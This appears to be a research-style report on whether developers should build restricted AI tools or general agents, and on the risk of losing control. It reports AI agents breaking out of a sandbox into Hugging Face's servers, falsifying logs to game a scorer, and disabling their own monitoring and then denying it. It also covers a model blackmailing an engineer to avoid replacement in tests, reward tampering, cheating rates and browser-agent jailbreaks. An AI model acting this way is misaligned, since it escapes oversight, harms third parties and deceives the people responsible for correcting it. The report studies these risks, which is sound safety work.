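# General agents or restricted tools: the safety trade-offs of two paths to advanced AI

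## What separates a tool from an agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. If asked to arrange a conference, for example, it will compare venues, write to hotels and pay a deposit. A general agent can work this way on most tasks that people do. A restricted tool is an AI system whose developers have deliberately limited how far it acts on its own, how many kinds of task it can do, or whether it pursues goals at all. People decide whether to use its results. For example, a restricted tool might predict the shape of a protein and leave a chemist to decide what to do with the prediction.

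Work on either restricted tools or general agents could lead to AI that outperforms people at most work. Researchers disagree about which kind of system developers should build and deploy on the way there, a choice this report calls the development path. The choice matters most in the transition period, the years between today's AI and such AI, while human oversight still makes a difference. The case for restricted tools rests mainly on the danger of loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The usual worry is that misalignment, when a system pursues outcomes that its developers and users did not intend, would lead to loss of control. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person deliberately causes harm with the help of an AI system. A tool may be as useful for that as an agent, so a path that lowers the risk of loss of control can leave the risk of misuse unchanged.

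### Karnofsky's proposal

The dispute took its present form in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people, might arrive within 20 to 100 years. In Karnofsky's summary of its view, such a machine would have a utility function, a score it acts to maximize, and enough power to reshape the world to raise that score. The Institute therefore wanted to work out in advance a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in harmony with what people want.

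Karnofsky thought this plan extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design and found no fault. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the Institute had simply assumed the machine would act.

His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the program. The program doesn't score what the user does next, so its scoring would not favour a misleading display.

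Karnofsky drew a general distinction from this. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well on P. Some software can run either way. Watson, the question-answering system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on the show, but its operators could have had it list the top candidates with a score for each.

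He distinguished this from an older idea, the oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either an AI with a utility function that people confined and questioned, or one whose utility function made it "wish" to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no utility function. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

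The distinction depends on whether programmers can separate scoring actions from executing them. Karnofsky argued that they can in nearly all existing software, and he suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence itself consists of considering and scoring possible actions before taking any. A programmer could then replace the instruction to execute an action with one to display the results. One objection was that good scoring may need fresh data, and gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its existing data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, and people can gradually let it skip reviews that experience has shown to be unnecessary.

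According to the entry on LessWrong, the forum where the critique appeared, Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, responded that a tool would raise similar specification and safety problems.

In *Tools versus agents*, another early reply, Stuart Armstrong located the problem in the tool's second step, summarizing its plan for the user. The best plan for a large goal will rarely be as simple as "cure all diseases" and will look more like a long series of payments, emails and computer commands, which a person can judge only through the summary. Whoever writes the standard for a good summary then faces much the same problem as the designer of a Friendly utility function. If the standard is that people in the future would agree the summary was good, a plan that includes altering people's minds until they agree would score very well. One commenter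 objected that Karnofsky probably had in mind something more transparent and far less powerful than the superintelligence Armstrong imagined. That objection works for route planners and their successors, but Karnofsky had made his claim for AGI too.

### Matters of degree

Under Karnofsky's test, a program either displays its answer or acts on it. Many systems built since then fall somewhere in between, and they differ from one another in several ways.

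In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defined AGI by the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. In May 2026, researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They adopted the same scheme but narrowed intelligence to domain intelligence, or skill within a particular field. Some familiar and hypothetical systems fit the scheme as follows.

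| System | Autonomy | Generality | Domain intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Protein-folding model | Low | Low | High |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| Self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | High | Low | High |
| Highly capable system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

The lawn mower works unattended but can only cut grass. The protein-folding model is better than any chemist at one problem but does nothing until somebody supplies a sequence. The car has two of the three properties, and a fault in it could kill people, but it poses very little risk of loss of control because it can only drive.

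*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, turns the scheme into a rule. Systems high in one property are the least problematic, those high in two need major efforts to manage, and for now nobody should build a system high in all three. Aguirre doesn't claim that everything short of AGI is safe, but he compares such systems to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and only the tiger is dangerous by nature. Developers must therefore keep at least one property low. They can confine a system to a sealed computing environment or make it wait for approval, train it for one field or remove its knowledge of dangerous ones, or use a weaker model where the task doesn't need the strongest. How low the property must be remains an open question, because Aguirre treats his categories as points on continuous spectra.

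For autonomy there is a finer scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the part that remains for the user. They imagined one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and varied only the user's role:

- As an operator, the user plans and runs the work, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
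- As a collaborator, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
- As a consultant, the user comments on plans and drafts that the agent produces, but cannot edit them directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something such as a password or a signature on a consequential step.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

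The model is the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. They also distinguish autonomy from the power to act. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision is more autonomous than one that has a browser, a code editor and a file system but asks for approval before every step.

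Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also treat agency as a matter of degree. They add two dimensions to autonomy and generality. These are efficacy, the ability to affect the environment directly, and goal complexity, the ability to break a complex goal into smaller ones and pursue them over a long time. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) applies their four dimensions to agents for government work.

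None of Aguirre's three properties concerns goals as such, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put goals at the centre in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, which are also matters of degree. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the means a system has to affect the world, such as internet access, accounts or machines. A fully conscious but paralysed person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system chooses its outputs for the outcomes they cause.

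The last of these is the hardest to picture, and one of their examples makes it more exact. Take a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, and suppose that 30% of the emails with a certain look are spam. Standard training scores the program by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true, and under that rule the best it can do is report 30%. Now let the developers count every spam email twice. If q is the true share of spam and p the reported probability, training maximises

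2q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and the best report becomes p = 2q/(1 + q), which for q = 0.3 is about 46%. The evidence is the same as before, but the program now leans towards one answer for a reason that has nothing to do with evidence. Bengio and colleagues count the first classifier as free of goals and the second as having a preference. By the same reasoning, a language model that developers train only to match the statistics of human text has no goals of its own. It acquires goal-directedness when developers tune it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around a model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and acts on its outputs, can add goals too, by writing them into every request.

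Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They argue this from the nature of agency, and no experiment supports it yet. This reasoning supports cutting a system's affordances, keeping goals out of it, or narrowing what it knows. Their design, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, greatly reduces the affordances and aims to eliminate the goals.

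The two schemes differ most over a highly capable system that only answers questions. Aguirre classes it as low in autonomy and so permits it, though it needs careful management. Under Bengio and colleagues' scheme, it may be highly intelligent and, after ordinary tuning, somewhat goal-directed, which leaves only its lack of affordances as protection. That protection is incomplete, because a system without internet access can still affect the world through the people who talk to it. Aguirre's restrictions are easier to check, however, because an inspector can see whether a system waits for approval, while any goals it has are internal to the trained network.

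### A user who pastes every answer

The definitions give different answers in a simple case. Suppose a chatbot has no tools and only writes answers. Its user wants to move a company's website to a new server and asks for the next command. The user pastes it, unread, into a command line (the window where a computer executes typed instructions), pastes the computer's response back into the chat, and asks again. After 200 rounds, the website has moved.

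The chatbot is a tool by Karnofsky's two steps in that it calculates and displays. But his second step also requires the person to learn what the action would cause and what the alternatives are. A bare command provides neither, and adding an explanation doesn't help if nobody reads it.

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how far a system's design lets it operate without the user. By that measure the chatbot has almost none, because every command goes through the user. But this user approves everything, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. They judge the risks of an agent that can earn money unaided to be similar to those of one that needs only a simple approval first. Aguirre's version of a tool requires meaningful human control, which rules out delegating the important decisions to the AI, as this user has done with all of them.

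Bengio and colleagues discuss a nearly identical situation, in which a user repeatedly asks a system without goals what an agent would do to reach some end, carries out the answers, and feeds the new observations back in. The user and the system together then form an agent, even if the user didn't intend it. The system provides the intelligence, the request provides the goal, and the user provides the affordances, or means of acting.

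Their classification is the most useful. If a dozen lines of code replaced the user and copied text back and forth, the effect on the server would be identical, and almost everyone would call the result an agent with a scaffold. So a company that sells only a question-answering model has not determined whether the model will become part of an agent. But the same chatbot is a tool again if the user reads and understands each command and sometimes refuses to run it. A user who skims the commands falls between these two cases, and most people are probably skimming by the two-hundredth command.

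When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, general AI systems were still mainly assistants that took few actions on their own. This was partly by design, but he thought it was largely because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. Companies were already moving towards agents. As of December 2026, the leading companies sell general agents to consumers, so anyone who argues for restricted tools is arguing against products already on the market.

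## The argument that general agents are harder to control

People who want developers to hold general agents back usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Training a system by rewarding outcomes can give it goals that nobody intended.
2. Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gains resources.
3. Broad abilities and long planning give a system the means to do both.
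4. Agents act faster than people can review their actions, and some of those actions are irreversible.

If all four premises are true, a developer could build an agent with the wrong goal, notice only after it had acted, and find that it resisted correction. The argument doesn't require malice, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the systems they fear would just be trying to achieve their goals. A restricted tool makes at least one of the premises false. A protein-folding model lacks the means, for example, and a system that waits for approval gives a reviewer time to read what it proposes.

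### Goals that nobody intended

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies use this method heavily to turn models that predict text into agents that finish tasks.

Goal misspecification occurs when the score an agent is trained to maximize differs from what its developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

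A better score would fix the problem in the boat race. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a score for ethical behaviour, because doing so seems to require listing every possible case. They compare this to drafting laws without loopholes, since people with enough at stake will find a way to obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A more capable system can also search harder for loopholes, so a score that is good enough for a weak agent may be dangerous for a strong one.

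Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is specified correctly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward by touching the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal the researchers intended.

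When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. This fix was easy because they knew what to vary, but a developer who trains an agent for office work doesn't know which features of the training tasks happen to coincide with success.

These examples show that training can produce unintended behaviour, but it is less clear whether that behaviour reflects a goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it and need not create a system that wants reward. The agent might learn only a habit. The difference matters because a habit should be tied to familiar situations, while a system with a goal will look for another way to achieve it when the usual one is blocked.

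OpenAI has described a case from its own training that lies somewhere between the two. It asked an agent to recreate a software package without access to the original. The agent used a flaw in the testing interface to reach the original and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a high reward, so training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI later found that similar attempts, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common over a training run. These attempts occurred on different tasks, so the agents had learned something more general than how to exploit one flaw.

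### Why an unintended goal might lead to a struggle for control

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. An agent whose goal is to keep a website online can't do that after somebody switches it off, and it can do it more reliably with spare servers and administrator passwords. Staying switched on and gaining resources and access would help an agent with almost any other task too. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect self-preservation and the pursuit of power to emerge from goals that look harmless. They add that an agent weaker than its developers would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win a conflict with them, so good behaviour before then would be poor evidence of good goals.

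Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne took this reasoning furthest in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably turn to reward tampering, or taking control of the process that delivers its reward. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards could have depended on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. These have always been the same, but the agent can test which one matters by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the agent learns that it should control what the camera sees. It then has a reason to stop people from removing the paper, and more resources would always make its position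 a little more secure.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of an experiment. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers prefer, and the experiment must not require it to give up much. Some way of seizing the reward must exist, and the agent must be able to beat the people who would stop it.

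The incentive to tamper also depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 per step, that people plan to switch the agent off after 1,000 steps, and that a failed attempt at tampering earns nothing. Honest work then earns 800 in total. If successful tampering would earn 1 per step for a million steps, even a 1% chance of success gives an expected reward of 10,000, so the agent does better by trying. If the agent cares only about the first 1,000 steps, successful tampering earns at most 1,000, so the chance of success must exceed 80% for tampering to be worthwhile. Developers could therefore weaken the incentive by training agents to care only about short periods, though this would make them somewhat less useful on long projects.

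Today's agents fit this theoretical model imperfectly. Developers usually reward a language model during training and then freeze its parameters before deployment, so it has no continuing stream of reward to capture. But it may still have learned to optimize for whatever appears to be grading it.

Experiments have produced some of the predicted behaviour in artificial settings. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. In another experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos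 5 shut down a rival (ITmedia, 2026). The designers of both tests set out to provoke extreme behaviour, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. But the tests are evidence that instrumental goals are not purely theoretical.

### The means to act on a bad goal

A general agent with the wrong goal can write programs, persuade people and move money, and it can combine these abilities in one plan, whereas a spam filter with the wrong goal can only mislabel email. Bengio and colleagues note that confining a general agent to the internet restricts it less than people tend to think, because someone could run an organisation entirely remotely. An AI system can also run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow.

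The plans are also getting longer. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, reported that agents could recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the source code (METR, 2026). Some of these tasks would take people weeks.

Still, finishing a long software project takes far less ability than holding out against everyone who wants to switch the system off. Arguments that agents are safe currently depend heavily on that gap. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that assessment in October, and its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"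 and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, much of the present safety margin will shrink as the models improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve as well.

### Speed and irreversible actions

The fourth premise applies even to agents with good goals. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can filter a harmful sentence before a user sees it, but can't recall an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. Small errors also add up over many steps, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. In one older test that the paper cites, even the safest agent misused its tools 23.9% of the time, although there was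 no attacker and the user had no bad intent.

Developers can let agents take reversible actions freely and require them to ask before taking any others. This works only while reviewers pay attention and the agent retains the instruction to ask. Li and colleagues describe cases in which agents lost that instruction. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, software summarises the earlier material to make room, and the summary can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Agents have then taken destructive actions that their users had explicitly ruled out. A developer can prevent this failure with software outside the model that blocks an action until a person approves it. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions to block, which is hard when the agent can do almost anything on a computer.

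### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally tested all four premises while running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another.

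The agents got around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

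The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

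The agents had modest goals. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents soon found their flags by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications. These efforts were useless because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents had found their flags.

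This is close to what the first two premises predict. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could exploit software, but the agents tried to get a passing score, and gathered credentials, access and helpers to do so. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

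The intrusion also supports the premise about means, since the agents achieved things together that none of them could have achieved alone. The evidence for the premise about speed is more mixed. The agents went from finding exposed credentials to broad access inside Hugging Face in about two days, and OpenAI connected the two events only on July 20. METR's investigators later had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it, though they called those agents often unreliable. But people had time to act. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to link suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to stop. A rule about how to respond to warnings would have helped more than faster review.

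By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to the *Fortune* article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, as *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

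### How often agents misbehave

Dramatic incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

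Some companies have nearly removed cheating from these scenarios, so it isn't an unavoidable result of training agents by reward. But even a low rate can produce many failures. In a passage that TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes, Gray Swan argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day and that developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and one with a rate of 4.1% would have a 98% chance. These figures are likely too high for most users, because everyday work probably offers fewer temptations than a test built to contain them.

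The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a measure built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 has the lowest cheating rate at 11%, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the next-best model cheats 39% of the time. Li and colleagues found wider disagreement when they ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks that covered different risks. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. A model that resists one kind of failure may be prone to another, so a single score isn't enough to show that an agent is safe.

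Agents are also more likely than chatbots to help people do harm. Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested 100 harmful behaviours in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024) and found that models which refused such requests in a chat often carried them out when they controlled a web browser. After people reworded the requests, a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-4o with tools completed between 48% and 55% of harmful tasks without any special wording, and 73% with a standard template for defeating refusals.

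A likely explanation is that developers had trained these models to refuse mostly by using conversations, and the training didn't carry over to clicking and typing. That would be another failure of generalisation, which more varied training could reduce. The models are two years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the comparison still shows that a safety test of a chatbot doesn't establish how the same model will behave once it has tools.

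### Do readable goals make agents safer?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They consider agents that consist of a language model and a scaffold that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Such an agent can receive its goal in English, so nobody has to translate the goal into a score, and the model can use what it knows about what people normally mean by such a request. It doesn't have to guess its goal from rewards, as the CoinRun agent did. People can also read and edit its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if advanced AI is coming anyway, it's better for it to come in this form than as agents that learn everything from reward.

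The argument was good for the agents of 2023, whose language models mostly imitated text and had comparatively little training on long tasks. Since then, companies have trained the models themselves by reward on the kind of work agents do, so the written goal is now only one influence on behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions asked for an exploit of a particular program, and the agents could restate those instructions accurately while doing something else. Their written goal no longer determined what they pursued, as it must for the argument's protection against misspecification and misgeneralisation to hold.

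Readability has proved more reliable. In their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts, the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. None of the falsification attempts OpenAI observed changed the records its monitors use. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight. Still, an agent that left no readable reasoning would have been much harder to catch.

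Agents may not stay readable. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide their behavior from monitors, because evading a monitor can be the most efficient way to earn the reward. To keep the advantage Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identified, developers would have to avoid training against the reasoning they rely on for oversight.

### Would ordinary safeguards be enough?

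Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI systems misbehave but deny that this calls for a different development path. In their view AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Hospitals, banks and other institutions adopt new systems slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences, and regulators often require them to. An agent would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, which would give people many chances to discover that it cheats. They would manage the remaining risk with methods familiar from other industries, such as audits, monitoring, limits on access, and automatic cut-offs like those regulators introduced for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

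OpenAI's findings give this position considerable support. After the intrusion, the company created a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI hadn't applied these ordinary safeguards to the evaluation, which on this reading is why the intrusion happened.

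AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the claim that control can be sufficient without alignment. The July events suggest one reason to doubt that claim. Slow adoption by cautious customers offered no protection, because the agents escaped from a developer's own research systems before the model had any customers. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agents, but they escaped it by combining previously unknown flaws. Safeguards that depend on anticipating an attacker's moves will become less reliable if the agent is better at finding such moves than the safeguards' builders.

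The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable agents will become. For agents as capable as those of 2026, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view of which safeguards would work, but gives less support to their expectation that organisations will use them. One of the best-funded AI companies in the world had effective safeguards and didn't use them where it ran its most dangerous experiments.

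### Over-persistence or a settled goal?

Many people attribute the incidents to agents trying too hard. In July, before the full investigations, Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI calls the intrusion an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the message board.

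An incident at Anthropic fits this reading even better. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the target of a hacking exercise, which made the exercise impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried to quit eight times, but the environment gave it no way to do so. It then found a stranger's computer on the internet, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. A way to quit would probably have prevented the attack.

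Calling this behavior "over-persistence" can excuse too much, though. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later walked that statement back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfigured test explains why an agent could reach the internet, but not why it would continue when it knew it was exceeding its instructions, as many agents did at Hugging Face. An agent that breaks into another company to get a passing score is misaligned, whether or not it has any other goals.

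The incidents offer no evidence of a settled goal that an agent would carry from task to task and protect from its developers. Some agents running on the same model joined the attack, while others refused. Changing the instructions and the software around the model greatly reduced the behaviour, which is easier to explain if the model had learned a tendency that depends on circumstances. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. A capable agent with a settled goal would have reason to conceal it, so none of this rules one out, but the agents in July were remarkably open about what they were doing.

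How much of the original argument holds depends on whether an agent's goal is lasting or temporary. An agent can do serious damage without a lasting goal, since the temporary goal of passing an impossible test was enough to make hundreds of agents seek access and evade controls. But the agent's reason to resist correction should end with the task. A permanent loss of control seems to require either a lasting goal or a task that never ends, and companies are now selling agents that run continuously. It is already difficult to tell temporary goals from lasting ones. In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied having done so. *ABC News* reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company said this might be benign over-persistence but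 that it had no satisfying explanation.

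## Whether a highly capable predictor can be kept free of goals

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued passing scores because training had rewarded them for results. Developers fit a weather model to past observations, but don't reward it for influencing the weather. If they could train a system only to predict and still give it as much knowledge as the best general agents have, people might get expert answers from a system that has no reason to resist correction.

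Karnofsky had distinguished his tools from oracles, which act in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined several ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Yudkowsky had given a reason for this danger in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, arguing that a process far better than people at bringing about outcomes, and that doesn't share their values, is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

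### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky thought a tool would avoid this problem because it wouldn't want anything. He had sketched one as a short program that tries every possible action and reports the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argued that nearly every line of this program hides a hard problem.

No program can try every action in an open-ended task, so it has to use shortcuts. Yudkowsky compared the problem to Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but researchers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outperformed people would have to invent similar methods itself, and its answers would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's wishes.

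The chosen plan is also hard to explain. If a player asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a search tree with billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as the planner predicts.

A programmer might therefore add a preference for plans that users understand. But the program then needs a criterion for choosing what to tell them, which is the problem Armstrong saw in a tool's summaries. Yudkowsky showed how several criteria fail. If the program scores the accuracy of what it tells people, it can do well by making a grim forecast come true. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient dies by suicide in despair,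 which ends the disease at no cost. If the program scores outcomes, it may give a false explanation that leads the user to the outcome it rates highly. If it scores happiness, it may do best by persuading the user to take drugs.

Yudkowsky claimed only that making a tool safe would take much the same skills as making an agent safe. He left open whether a tool might still be the best design. His examples overstate how often people would have to accept answers they cannot check, since a laboratory can make the protein and test it without following the planner's reasoning. But nobody can run a trial of a plan to reorganise an economy. The problem of the criterion is more general, because it arises for any program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

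Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* raises a further difficulty. Suppose a user asks an AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the user's most capable planner. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without being explicit about it, either by being so complicated that nobody notices the effect or by leading people to consult the AI so often that they end up carrying out its decisions.

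The argument requires the tool to search thoroughly through plans, including plans that change the tool itself, which a route planner's search leaves out. Despite the title, it doesn't require the tool to want anything. A person would still have to accept a plan and carry it out, so the argument shows at most that a tool may recommend building an agent.

### Predictions that make themselves true

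A system that never plans can still influence events, because people act on forecasts. If developers score an oracle on whether its answers come true, it may learn to phrase them as self-fulfilling prophecies. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want the opposite, a warning that prevents what it describes.

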